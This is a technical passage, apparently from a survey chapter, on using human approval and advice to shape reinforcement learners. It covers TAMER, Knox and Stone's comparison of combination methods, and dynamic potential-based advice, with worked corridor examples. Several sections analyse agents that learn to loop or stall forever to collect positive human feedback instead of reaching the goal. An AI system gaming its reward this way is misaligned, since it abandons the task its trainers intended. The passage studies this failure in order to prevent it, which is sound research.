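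Thomaz and colleagues planned a new version of the game with a second mouse button for guidance. Right-clicking an object would make Sophie try to choose an action involving it, so guidance would affect the choice of action but not the reward. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested a version of Sophie that accepted guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

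### Advice in words

Advice in words has to be converted into a number before it can be added to reward. *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions* (Papudesi and Huber, 2003) turns the advice into extra reward, which a navigating robot receives on top of its task reward. Wrong advice could create loops, so Papudesi and Huber set formal bounds on the size of the extra reward to prevent them.

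Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, changed the action values and left the reward as it was. Their agents played keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20-by-20-metre field. The keepers earned a constant reward for each time step they kept the ball. A keeper with the ball could hold it or pass to a teammate, and used a version of Sarsa to learn how long play would last after each choice.

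A parser first translated the English advice into CLang, a formal language for coaching soccer programs, so that "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" became a condition and an instruction. The researchers had 500 CLang statements with English translations to train the parser on. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the rest largely right. Then, whenever a rule's condition held, the program added 2.0 to the value of the action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 if the rule advised against the action.

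The learning algorithm used the sum of the keeper's own estimate and this adjustment, so a keeper could unlearn bad advice. Suppose a keeper correctly values holding the ball at 10, and a rule raises the total to 12. Play after holding is shorter than a value of 12 would imply, so Sarsa's errors are negative on average and lower the keeper's own estimate. Once that estimate reaches 8, the total is 10 again and the advice has no effect.

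Kuhlmann and colleagues don't mention potentials, but their method is arithmetically the same as look-ahead advice, which *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* had introduced the year before. The adjustment of +2, −2 or 0 serves as the potential, so if the keepers had stored their values in a table, the advice would have been equivalent to a set of starting values. Instead, they estimated values from 13 distances and angles, using a formula with adjustable weights, while the rules could refer to any feature of the field. Such a formula may not be able to cancel a rule exactly, so some bad advice could remain however long the keepers trained.

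The researchers tried four rules, which they describe as first thoughts from watching the players. Each rule applied from the start of training to the end, so nobody was giving advice in response to what the keepers did. Play lasted longer than with no advice when the keepers were told to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres, or to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field. A rule to pass along open lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges gave no consistent benefit. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone. The researchers suspect that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out, as they would if each added 2.0 to a different option.

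In *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda let a user give a robot spoken feedback while it was learning. They translated praise and criticism into positive and negative numbers and added these to the environment reward without using a potential. They accepted that such rewards would be inconsistent, change over time and sometimes mislead the robot, but argued that it would still converge as long as most of the rewards given in each state were consistent with the goal. In their experiments, the robot learned faster with this feedback than with conventional reinforcement learning, even when the feedback was fairly noisy.

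Their condition concerns the trainer and doesn't rule out loops, since the trainer in the three-state corridor met it and the agent still looped. Equal punishment for backward moves would have prevented this, but Sophie's trainers gave more than twice as much praise as criticism, so a designer can't count on people to balance the two.

### Where approval differs from environment reward

Adding approval to the reward treats the two as the same kind of quantity. In the standard theory, environment reward is a fixed function of the state and action, perhaps with some random noise. It arrives with the action that earned it and is already in the units the agent should add up. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argue in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that human approval meets none of these conditions. They wrote it as a position paper and call their claims about trainers conjectures,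 but the records from LambdaMOO and Sophie's kitchen support several of them.

People give approval some time after the action they are judging. Knox and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment on visual search in which people took at least 0.3 seconds to respond. A robot that acts ten times a second takes about three more actions in that time, so an ordinary learning rule credits the approval to the wrong action. Cobot largely avoided this problem by acting only every few minutes. It had a different problem, because some users rewarded its replies to their remarks, and those replies were not among the nine actions it was learning to choose.

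Approval is also inconsistent, sometimes even when the trainer is teaching well. Knox and colleagues compare a trainer to someone teaching a dog to touch a mark on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, later only for touching it, and later still only for touching it high up. The same approach to the wall therefore earns a reward early in training and nothing later. An agent that assumes a fixed reward would lower its estimate of the value of approaching the wall.

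A trainer's declining attention has a similar effect, because a program that adds approval to reward records silence as zero approval. Suppose a trainer has rewarded an action with 1 so often that approval contributes 1 to the action's estimated value. With a learning rate of 0.5, that contribution falls to 0.5 after the action is taken once without a press, and to 0.125 after three times. The program therefore gradually loses what it was taught, even if the trainer stopped pressing because they were satisfied.

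Positive bias rewards an agent for prolonging the task. Suppose a trainer sends messages at the average rates from Sophie's kitchen, 0.77 per action with 69.8% positive. If each message is worth 1 or −1 and is unrelated to what the agent does, feedback adds an average of about 0.305 per action. In the three-state corridor, with a discount factor of 0.95, wandering forever would be worth about 6.1, while finishing from the last state would be worth 5.3. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the same feedback would be worth only about 1.2, so an agent that gives less weight to future rewards has much less to gain from stalling.

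Scale would be a problem even with a prompt, consistent and balanced trainer. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many units of environment reward a press should be worth. The designer would have to tune this number for each task, and probably for each trainer, or else the trainer would have to understand the reward function. They also object that adding approval to the reward loses information, because the agent can no longer tell which part of the sum was a person's judgment of the action's long-term value.

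### Fading the human signal

One way to limit the damage is to train the agent on R + βR_h and shrink β, the weight on the human term, towards zero as learning goes on. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes an early, related method by Maclin and colleagues from 2005, which penalizes the agent for not following advice and reduces the penalty as the agent gains experience.

Fading works in the long run because the agent's updates come to depend on R alone. Each new visit to a state and action reduces the weight of old approval in the estimate, and a table of values can recover completely. But the agent must still be exploring after the approval fades, and its learning rate must not have shrunk too far. If exploration fades on the same schedule as β, the agent may stop trying alternatives before its estimates have recovered.

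Fading does not prevent looping while β is still large. In the three-state corridor, the agent prefers looping whenever a press is worth more than about 0.57. If each press starts out worth 1 and β shrinks by 0.1% at every step, the agent has a reason to loop for roughly the first 560 steps. Reducing β once per episode would be worse, because a looping agent never ends the episode, so β would never shrink. A faster schedule shortens the risky period but also withdraws good advice before the agent can learn much from it.

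## Combining a learned model of approval with environment reward, 2008 to 2012

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, two of the three researchers who had argued against adding approval to reward, built an agent that ignores environment reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which they first presented in 2008. A TAMER agent learns a human reinforcement model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts how much approval the trainer would give for each action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction.

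### How TAMER works

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and has one key for approval and another for disapproval. At every time step the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. If not, it doesn't update the model, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned when the trainer is silent, unlike an agent that adds approval to its reward.

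The program has to work out which action each press refers to. In Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second, it credits the whole press to the latest placement. Matching presses to actions is harder for a simulated car that acts every 150 milliseconds, because the trainer can't react before the next action. Knox and Stone assumed that a press on this task refers to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each time step gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

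Suppose a press arrives just as a time step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent to get credit. The step before it began 0.30 seconds ago and overlaps 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window, so it gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that lie wholly inside the window and get 0.375 each.

The program fits the model by ordinary regression, adjusting a formula to make its outputs match known values. It compares the press with the model's credit-weighted prediction for the recent steps and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If Ĥ were a table of zeros, with a step size of 0.5 and a press worth 1, the error would be 1 and the three credited entries would rise by 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875. In their experiments, Knox and Stone used a formula with adjustable weights, so a press in one state also changed the predictions for similar states.

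The agent then takes the action with the largest Ĥ(s,a). It doesn't add up future approval, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0 for the human signal. A TAMER agent given the same presses that trapped an ordinary learner in the three-state corridor learns that Ĥ is 1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it walks to the goal.

Knox and Stone found that the trainer can usually get the agent to try new actions, even though it always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Repeated disapproval lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action's prediction is higher. They add that this fails if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

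### Fast learning that levels off

Nine people trained Tetris agents, which were clearing an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Knox and Stone's version of Sarsa took hundreds of games to reach about 30 lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The best program in the comparison, a genetic algorithm, learned nothing in its first 500 games but was clearing 586,103 lines per game after 3,000.

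The other task was mountain car, in which a car starts in the valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each time step. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 episodes each, with the first run as practice. On average, their agents beat a version of Sarsa tuned for quick learning. They also beat a version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which it caught up. Agents trained by the best five trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa versions, while those trained by the worst five fell somewhat behind the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

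Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this pattern to the information in each signal. A trainer judges an action with its long-term effects in mind, so a single press can indicate whether the action was good or bad, and it arrives within a second or so. Environment reward is often sparse, as in chess, where every move before the last earns 0. But trainers make mistakes, get bored and settle for mediocre play, whereas environment reward defines the task and so cannot be wrong about it. Knox and Stone therefore looked for ways to use Ĥ early and correct it later with environment reward.

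### Eight ways to use the model

In the 2010 experiments, the trainer had already finished, so Ĥ was fixed. The learner was Sarsa(λ), which applies each temporal-difference error to recent steps as well as the latest one. Knox and Stone wanted methods that would work with nearly any representation of Ĥ and Q. They also required the human influence to fade over time or with repeated visits, so that the optimal policies would stay the same. They tried eight methods. In the table, β is a weight that shrinks, c is a constant, and the last column compares the agent's average reward over the whole run with that of the best version of Sarsa(λ) alone.

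| Method | Rule | Result over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward addition | R′ = R + βĤ(s,a) | Better |
| Extra feature | Ĥ(s,a) becomes one more input to the formula for Q | Worse |
| Starting values | Train Q to approximate cĤ(s,a) before learning begins | Not consistently better |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + cĤ(s,a), in choices and in updates | Better |
| Extra action | Add the option "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
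| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | Best |
| Control sharing | With probability p, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a); otherwise choose as usual | Second best |
| State potential | R′ = R + c[Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)], with Φ(s) = max over a of Ĥ(s,a) | Little effect |

Knox and Stone ran all the tests on mountain car, using two of the 19 trainers' models: the best one and one of roughly average quality. They ran each condition at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each time. The weight β and, in control sharing, the probability p shrank by 2% after each episode, halving in about 34 episodes. For each method that needed a weight, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported results for the best one, so the results show how each method performs with a well-tuned weight.

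A method counted as successful if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, either in total reward or in performance over the last 100 episodes. With the average model, several methods succeeded on both measures. With the best model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than following the trainer's model throughout. Even when Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) alone 1,000 episodes, it mostly failed to reach the level that the successful combinations had reached in 500.

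They ran every experiment with two sets of starting values for Q. The optimistic values were all 0, which is too high in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. The pessimistic values were about −120, slightly below the value of a good policy. Sarsa(λ) on its own did better with the optimistic values, but nearly every combination did better with the pessimistic ones.

Exploration by optimism and guidance by a human work against each other, at least in this task. Optimistic estimates can only fall, and an action's estimate falls when the agent takes it. If Ĥ pushes the agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions drop first, and the neglected actions look better by comparison. The agent then has to try the neglected actions to discover that they are worse, which the trainer was trying to help it avoid. With pessimistic values, following a good trainer raises the estimates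 of the actions the trainer recommends.

Knox and Stone noticed that, of the eight methods, three of the four that did well used an influence that faded smoothly, while none of the worst four used a fading weight. Three of the weakest methods changed the value formula or its starting point. Knox and Stone suggest that these changes may have made their settings unsuitable, because they had tuned them for the original formula and deliberately did not retune them. The extra feature probably had another problem, because adjusting the single weight on Ĥ changes the estimate for every state and action at once.

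### Why the state potential did so little

The method in the last row of the table was the first attempt to turn a model of live approval into a potential. Knox and Stone found it the least influential of the eight methods, with a small improvement from the best trainer's model and almost none from the average one. They call it a good-faith attempt and conclude that human feedback is mostly about which action is better in a given state and carries little information about which states are better.

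A simple case makes the difficulty plain. Suppose the trainer approves of the best action in every state with +1. The highest value of Ĥ is then 1 everywhere, so Φ is constant, and with γ = 1 the shaping reward is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 1 − 1 = 0

The trainer has taught the agent which action is correct in each cell, but taking the maximum discards that information. Discounting doesn't help. In the three-state corridor with γ = 0.95 and the goal's potential at 0, every move that ends short of the goal gets −0.05, whether forward or back, and the move into the goal gets −1. Potentials of 0, 1 and 2 gave that agent useful early feedback because they rose towards the goal, but the trainer's approval stays constant because stepping forward is equally correct in every cell.

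Real trainers are less uniform, so Φ will vary somewhat from state to state. But a state's highest predicted approval may be large just because the trainer was more attentive there or was pleased by an improvement, and neither need reflect progress towards the goal. Knox and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in their 2009 work on TAMER, where modelling approval as a function of the state alone produced no appreciable learning. To teach through such a model, a trainer would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas a model of states and actions only has to rank the best action highest in each state. Knox and Stone also suggest that their trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which makes no use of information about states. Trainers who knew that the agent needed to learn which states were good might have given different feedback.

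The published formula also departs from the standard potential form: it omits γ and has subscripts that pair the current state with the previous one instead of the next. The missing γ makes no difference if the agent's discount factor is 1. But Knox and Stone tuned the agent's internal discount factor along with five other settings, and if it was below 1, the shaping reward was not exactly policy-invariant.

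The 2010 paper notes in a footnote that mountain car violates the 1999 theorem's assumption that every policy eventually reaches the final state, since a car that never accelerates stays in the valley forever. The violation is probably harmless here, because Ĥ lay between −1 and 1. The shaping rewards on any path can therefore total at most 2c, while a car that never arrives loses 1 at every step without limit, so a potential bounded this way could not make staying in the valley the better choice.

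### Q augmentation as look-ahead advice

The weak result applies to potentials over states. Q augmentation, which did better, is also a form of potential-based shaping, but its potential is over states and actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) note its connection to look-ahead advice, the 2003 method that adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action.

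Q augmentation replaces Q by Q + cĤ wherever it appears, so the temporal-difference error becomes

R + [γcĤ(s′,a′) − cĤ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The term in square brackets is the shaping reward of look-ahead advice with Φ = cĤ. The agent also chooses its actions using Q + cĤ, as look-ahead advice requires, so the two methods are the same.

Knox and Stone state two conditions for the two methods to be equivalent. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the rule for choosing actions must not change when the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. The common ε-greedy rule, which chooses a random action with probability ε, meets the second condition. The mountain-car agent had a continuous range of positions and speeds and used function approximation to estimate its values, so Knox and Stone call the two methods nearly equivalent in practice.

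The corridor presses therefore contain enough information for a useful potential, as long as the potential has a separate value for each action in a state. A potential that depends only on the state reduces the same presses to a constant.

Since look-ahead advice is equivalent to a set of starting values, Q augmentation and the starting-values method should have performed alike in the 2010 experiments. But Q augmentation beat the best Sarsa(λ) with both trainers' models, and the starting-values method did not do so consistently. Part of the gap may have arisen because the formula for Q could only approximate Ĥ. The methods also differ as Knox and Stone describe them. Q augmentation adds cĤ to Q's existing starting values, while the starting-values method replaces them with cĤ, which would remove the pessimism that helped the other combinations.

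### A second task and a range of weights

In 2012 Knox and Stone retested the four methods that had worked, using a range of weights and adding a second task. They named the methods reward shaping (direct reward addition), Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. The second task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the only model of approval for this task. The mountain-car tests reused the earlier training records, with at least 40 runs per condition.

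Full success now meant beating both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, in both total reward and performance at the end of the run.

| Method | Changes the learning update | Directly changes action choice | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | No | Yes | Won all four | Won all four |
| Control sharing | No | Yes | Won all four | Won all four |
| Q augmentation | Yes | Yes | Won three | Won all four, but well below the two above |
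| Direct reward addition | Yes | No | Won three | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) alone |

The order was the same when they varied the weight β. They considered how badly each method performed at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any single weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then direct reward addition. Sensitivity to the weight may matter more to a designer than the best scores, since searching for the one weight at which a method works could use up the practice the trainer was meant to save.

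Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update to the agent's value estimates. They explain that people add human signals to reward to guide exploration, but the added reward changes exploration only by first distorting those estimates. Biasing the choice of action guides exploration immediately and lets the agent learn accurate values from experience.

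The argument is sensible, but it rests on little data. All the human input in this comparison came from three models of approval, one chosen because it was the best of 19 and another made by an author. Repeating a condition 40 times measures chance variation in the agent's performance, but not how results would differ with another trainer. The comparison also confounds the choice of method with the fading of β, which faded after each episode for every method except Q augmentation. The only state potential in the 2010 study had already been dropped, so the 2012 results bear on direct reward addition and one potential over states and actions. They don't show how a better potential over states would perform.

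Some support came from outside these two tasks. Knox and Stone cite 2011 work by Sridharan that found action biasing helpful in keepaway, the simulated soccer task, with a β that grew when the agent's own policy agreed with the trainer's model. In 2013, *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, also argued that feedback works better as a label on the policy than as reward. Later papers sometimes overstated the result. *Newtonian Action Advice* cites the 2010 study among the studies showing that it is more efficient to use critique as policy information than as reward, though direct reward addition was one of the methods that succeeded in that study. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) still described effective ways of combining the two sources of reward as yet to be explored. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues built policy invariant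 explicit shaping (PIES) on action biasing.

### Training while the agent learns

All of these comparisons used a finished model of approval, but a person watching a robot will want to step in when they see it going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) let trainers do this with two of the methods, action biasing and direct reward addition. In each 500-episode run, training lasted 10 episodes and began at the start, after 20 episodes or after 60. Two of the authors did the training, completing 120 sessions between them.

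Action biasing beat Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting times. Direct reward addition also helped at first, but the agent's performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took roughly another 100 episodes to recover. Overall, this agent earned less reward than Sarsa(λ) alone, though the difference was not always significant.

Knox and colleagues blame the way approval builds up in the agent's estimates. Adding Ĥ to the reward makes the learned value a sum of two parts:

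Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ

Q_R is the expected total of environment reward, and Q_Ĥ is the expected total of predicted approval. The task has a discount factor of 1, so approval predicted for the distant future counts in full. Soon after training, the updates have propagated little of this future approval, and Q_Ĥ stays close to the trainer's immediate judgements. Later it becomes a total of future approval, which the trainer never meant to express. If the human part had its own discount factor of 0, Q_Ĥ would equal Ĥ, and the sum would be Q_R + Ĥ, which action biasing uses to choose actions.

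The weights in this experiment would also have allowed a positive reward cycle. The weight on Ĥ could be as high as 10, and the environment gave a reward of −1 per step, so at the maximum weight any predicted approval above 0.1 made the total reward for an extra step positive. Such a cycle can't be the whole explanation, because the same weight had worked when a finished model guided the agent. Knox and colleagues report only the agents' scores, so it is unclear whether the cars were repeating movements that earned predicted approval.

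Some agents that followed Ĥ alone did loop, performing well from most starting positions but going back and forth forever from others. When action biasing combined the same flawed models with environment reward, the flaws made little difference. For training from the start, the average reward per episode was −99 with models that could loop and −98 with models that always reached the goal. The agent received a reward of −1 for every wasted step, which lowered its estimates for the looping actions until those estimates outweighed Ĥ.

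### Letting the human influence grow and fade by region

Live training requires a different way to set β. Shrinking it after every episode would leave a trainer who arrives late with almost no influence. A single large β would also apply Ĥ in parts of the task where the trainer has never given feedback and its predictions are guesses. Knox and his coauthors wanted the trainer's influence to be strong where the trainer had recently given feedback and weak elsewhere.

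Their solution keeps a memory of training for each of the features that describe the agent's situation. In mountain car these features are overlapping patches of position and speed, each with a value between 0 and 1 that is highest when the car is near the centre of the patch. Every patch has a trace, eᵢ, which also lies between 0 and 1. In the 2012 version, the trainer has a button that switches training on and off. While it is on, each trace rises by 0.2 times the current value of its feature, fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. While it is off, all the traces shrink by a fixed factor at every step. The weight on the human model is then

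β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose the car is mostly in one patch, with a feature value of 0.8, and slightly in another, with 0.2. If the trainer has fully covered the first patch and never visited the second, β is 0.8c. In a region where all the traces are zero, β is zero and the agent behaves as if it had no trainer. In the 2011 version, where only a press could raise the traces, the shrinking factor was 0.9998 per step, which reduces the influence to about a tenth over 100 episodes.

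For action biasing on mountain car, Knox and Stone set c to 100. Action values here are minus the number of steps to the goal, so at full strength a difference of 1 in predicted approval offsets a difference of 100 steps. In practice, the trainer takes control in the region they are teaching and gradually hands it back. The agent therefore responds visibly to feedback, which helps people learn how to train it, but this conflicts with another of Knox and Stone's aims, that a trainer who arrives late should be able to keep the good parts of what the agent has learned. As a compromise, they let the traces build up over several steps. Control sharing is harder for live trainers, because the agent can switch between two policies from one step to the next and the trainer may not know which one they are judging.

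Knox and Stone tested both methods on both tasks, with human training starting either in the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. One author did all the training, and each condition had only three runs because a live session can't be replayed with different settings. Both methods scored higher than Sarsa(λ) alone in every condition. The smallest gain was for late training with control sharing on cart-pole, where the reward was still almost twice that of Sarsa(λ) alone. With so few runs, none of these differences is statistically significant.

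Agents trained from the start earned more reward over a whole run than agents trained later. Knox and Stone also compared the two groups over equal stretches, starting from the episode in which training began, to find out whether a late trainer should discard what the agent had already learned. The agents with prior learning did better in three of the four comparisons and about the same in the other, even though they received fewer episodes of training.

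Neither live study included Q augmentation, which Knox, Setapen and Stone considered impractical in this setting. Every press changes Ĥ, and therefore Q + cĤ, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the task. The link to look-ahead advice also no longer holds, because if the trainer presses the button between two moves, the potential the agent gains on the first can differ from the potential it loses on the second, and the agent keeps the difference.

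## Learning a potential from live advice, 2012 to 2015

Approval does not translate directly into a potential. Suppose a trainer approves of action a in state s, and a programmer records this as Φ(s,a) = 1, with a potential of 0 for every other pair of state and action. If γ is 1, an agent that takes the approved action and then moves on to any other pair receives

F = Φ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = 0 − 1 = −1

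The approved action earns a penalty, and approving of every correct action doesn't fix this. In the three-state corridor with γ = 0.95, suppose Φ is 1 for every forward action and 0 for every backward one. A forward step followed by another forward step then earns −0.05, while a backward step followed by a forward step earns 0.95.

In look-ahead advice, the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, so the advice still favours the right moves. But the trainer meant the press as a reward, and the agent receives a reward with the wrong sign. The trainer could fix this by also assigning potentials to the state-action pairs that come next, but they would have to know where each action leads. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to let people specify the shaping reward itself and have the program work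 out the potential.

A program that learns a potential from advice has to change it while the agent is learning, but the proofs from 1999 and 2003 covered only fixed potentials. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) worked out the theory for changing potentials over states.

### Potentials that change during learning

Several programs were already updating their potentials during learning without a proof that this was safe. One published opinion held that the potential had to settle before the agent could, which seems reasonable, since an agent can hardly finish learning while its rewards keep changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potential need not settle at all if the shaping reward has the form

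F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′.

The times matter because the potential added when the agent enters a state has to cancel with the potential subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the agent enters state 1 of the corridor when the state's potential is 1, and receives γ × 1. While the agent is there, the trainer raises the potential to 3. When the agent leaves, it should lose 1, the potential on arrival. If the program subtracts the current value, 3, the agent is penalised by an extra 2. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a state's potential tends to fall between arrival and departure, perhaps because the trainer praises the agent for getting there and then loses interest, subtracting the current value leaves the agent with a net gain on every visit, and it may learn to keep coming back.

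With the correct times, every potential after the first appears once as a gain and once as an equal loss, and the telescoping sum works as before. Over an endless path the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀,t₀), so that

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,t)

As with a fixed potential, the shift at any given moment is the same for every action in a state.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with deliberately unhelpful potentials. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random number lay between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from it. Although neither potential converged, over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes the agents in both conditions still learned the 41-step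 route, but they took longer than an agent without shaping.

Wiewiora had shown that a fixed state potential is equivalent to a set of starting values, but this equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning. Suppose two agents are in state 1 of the corridor with a learning rate of 0.5, one shaped by potentials of 0, 1 and 2 and the other given those numbers as starting values. A step forward normally raises both estimates by 0.45. If the trainer raises the potential of state 2 from 2 to 4 just before the step, the shaped agent receives 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 and raises its estimate by 1.4, while the other agent still raises its by 0.45. The difference affects only the forward action, so it can change which action looks best. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no choice of starting values can reproduce this, because the programmer doesn't know beforehand how the potential will change.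 A trainer who joins halfway through can therefore still influence where the agent explores. For an agent learning alone under the usual conditions for convergence, the difference is temporary.

The guarantee has limits, which Bahrpeyma describes in more detail than the 2012 paper. As with fixed potentials, the potential's values must stay bounded in a task without an end, and the final value in an episode is usually set to zero. To fade a potential with a shrinking weight w, a programmer must put the weight inside the difference, as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s). Multiplying the whole shaping reward by w instead breaks the cancellation.

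Under Bahrpeyma's other condition, the guarantee applies to the original task if the potential changes only with time. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or policy, the result holds only for a much larger problem whose states include those quantities, and it does not guarantee that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. The random potentials in the maze did not depend on what the agent had learned. Potentials learned from a live trainer are a harder case because the trainer watches the agent and responds to it.

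### Turning advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and Devlin, with Peter Vrancx and Ann Nowé, called their method dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). It begins with the shaping reward that the trainer wants and works backwards to the potential. On average, the shaping reward for a pair of state and action should equal the advice reward for that pair:

γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = R_h(s,a)

Moving the terms around gives

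Φ(s,a) = −R_h(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the agent's current policy, in a task where the reward is −R_h. The required potential is therefore an action value, namely the total discounted advice that the agent can expect from now on, with a minus sign. An agent that already runs Sarsa to estimate Q can run it a second time to estimate Φ. At each step, the program does the following:

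1. It observes the environment reward R, the advice R_h and the next state s′, and chooses the next action a′.
2. It moves Φ(s,a) towards −R_h(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) by a fraction η, the learning rate for the potential.
3. It computes the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), using the value of Φ(s,a) from before the update.
4. It updates Q(s,a) by the ordinary Sarsa rule, with R + F as the reward.

In the corridor, suppose the trainer gives 1 for every forward move and 0 for every backward move, and the agent's policy is to go forward. From state 2 there is one approved move left, so Φ(2,forward) = −1. From state 1 there are two, so Φ(1,forward) = −1 − 0.95 = −1.95, and in the same way Φ(0,forward) = −2.85. The shaping reward for stepping from state 1 to state 2 is then

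0.95 × (−1) − (−1.95) = 1

which is what the trainer gave. The other two forward moves also earn 1. For stepping back from state 2, the potential is 0.95 × (−1.95) = −1.85. The agent goes forward from state 1 afterwards, and the shaping reward comes to 0.95 × (−1.95) + 1.85 = 0, again matching the advice.

These figures hold only once Φ has converged. At first, all the potentials are zero and a press changes nothing in the reward. With η = 0.5 and a trainer who approves of every forward move, the shaping rewards on the first few walks to the goal are:

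| Walk | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| After convergence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each potential depends on the one after it, so the reward approaches the advice first at the end of the path and later at the beginning. On a long path, the agent needs many repetitions before it receives the trainer's approval of early moves at full strength. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore expected simple advice to work best, since the program learns it sooner. They gave encouraged actions a single positive value and everything else 0, and thought that advice of one sign would be more robust than a mixture of praise and punishment.

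Even after convergence, the match holds only on average. If the environment is random, or the agent sometimes explores, the shaping reward on one particular move is

F = R_h(s,a) + γ(Φ(s′,a′) − E[Φ(s′,a′)])

The extra term compares the potential the agent reached with the potential it could expect. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe it as encouragement for moves that turn out better than expected. But Φ is the value of negated advice, so a higher potential means that less approval lies ahead. When all the advice is positive, the term therefore slightly raises the reward if the agent lands somewhere with less approval to come than expected, and slightly lowers it if there is more. The term averages out to zero, but it makes the reward noisier.

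### Two learning speeds

The derivation above assumes a fixed policy, but the agent's policy changes as it learns. When a change in Q alters the policy, the total advice the agent can expect also changes, so the potential that was correct for the old policy is wrong for the new one. The altered shaping reward then feeds back into Q.

Harutyunyan and colleagues dealt with this by making Q learn more slowly than Φ. The ratio of Q's learning rate to Φ's, α/η, must go to zero. The policy is then nearly constant over any short period, which gives Φ time to catch up, so on Q's timescale Φ is always close to its converged value. This is called a two-timescale system, and standard theorems give conditions for its convergence. The 2015 paper outlines how one of them would apply but omits the full analysis.

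In their experiments, η stayed constant at 0.1 or 0.2, while α started at 0.05 and was multiplied by 0.999 at each update. This meets the condition on the ratio. But the theorems also require the slow learning rates to add up to infinity, so that the agent can always recover from a bad start, and a rate that shrinks by a constant factor has a finite sum. The convergence argument therefore did not strictly cover their settings. This is common in reinforcement learning, where programmers often choose learning rates by what works.

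Harutyunyan and colleagues needed convergence only to make F match the advice. They held that policy invariance did not depend on convergence, because the telescoping argument works for any sequence of potentials.

### The claim that the best policy stays the same

After convergence, the agent receives on average the same reward as if the programmer had added the advice directly to the reward. In the corridor, this made looping forever worthwhile. Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless claimed that DPBA was safe because its shaping rewards were still differences of potentials.

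Their argument combined the two existing results. They took look-ahead advice, with its potential over states and actions, and gave the potential a time, as Devlin and Kudenko had done for states. Summing the shaping rewards from the start of learning, they found that everything cancels except the first potential:

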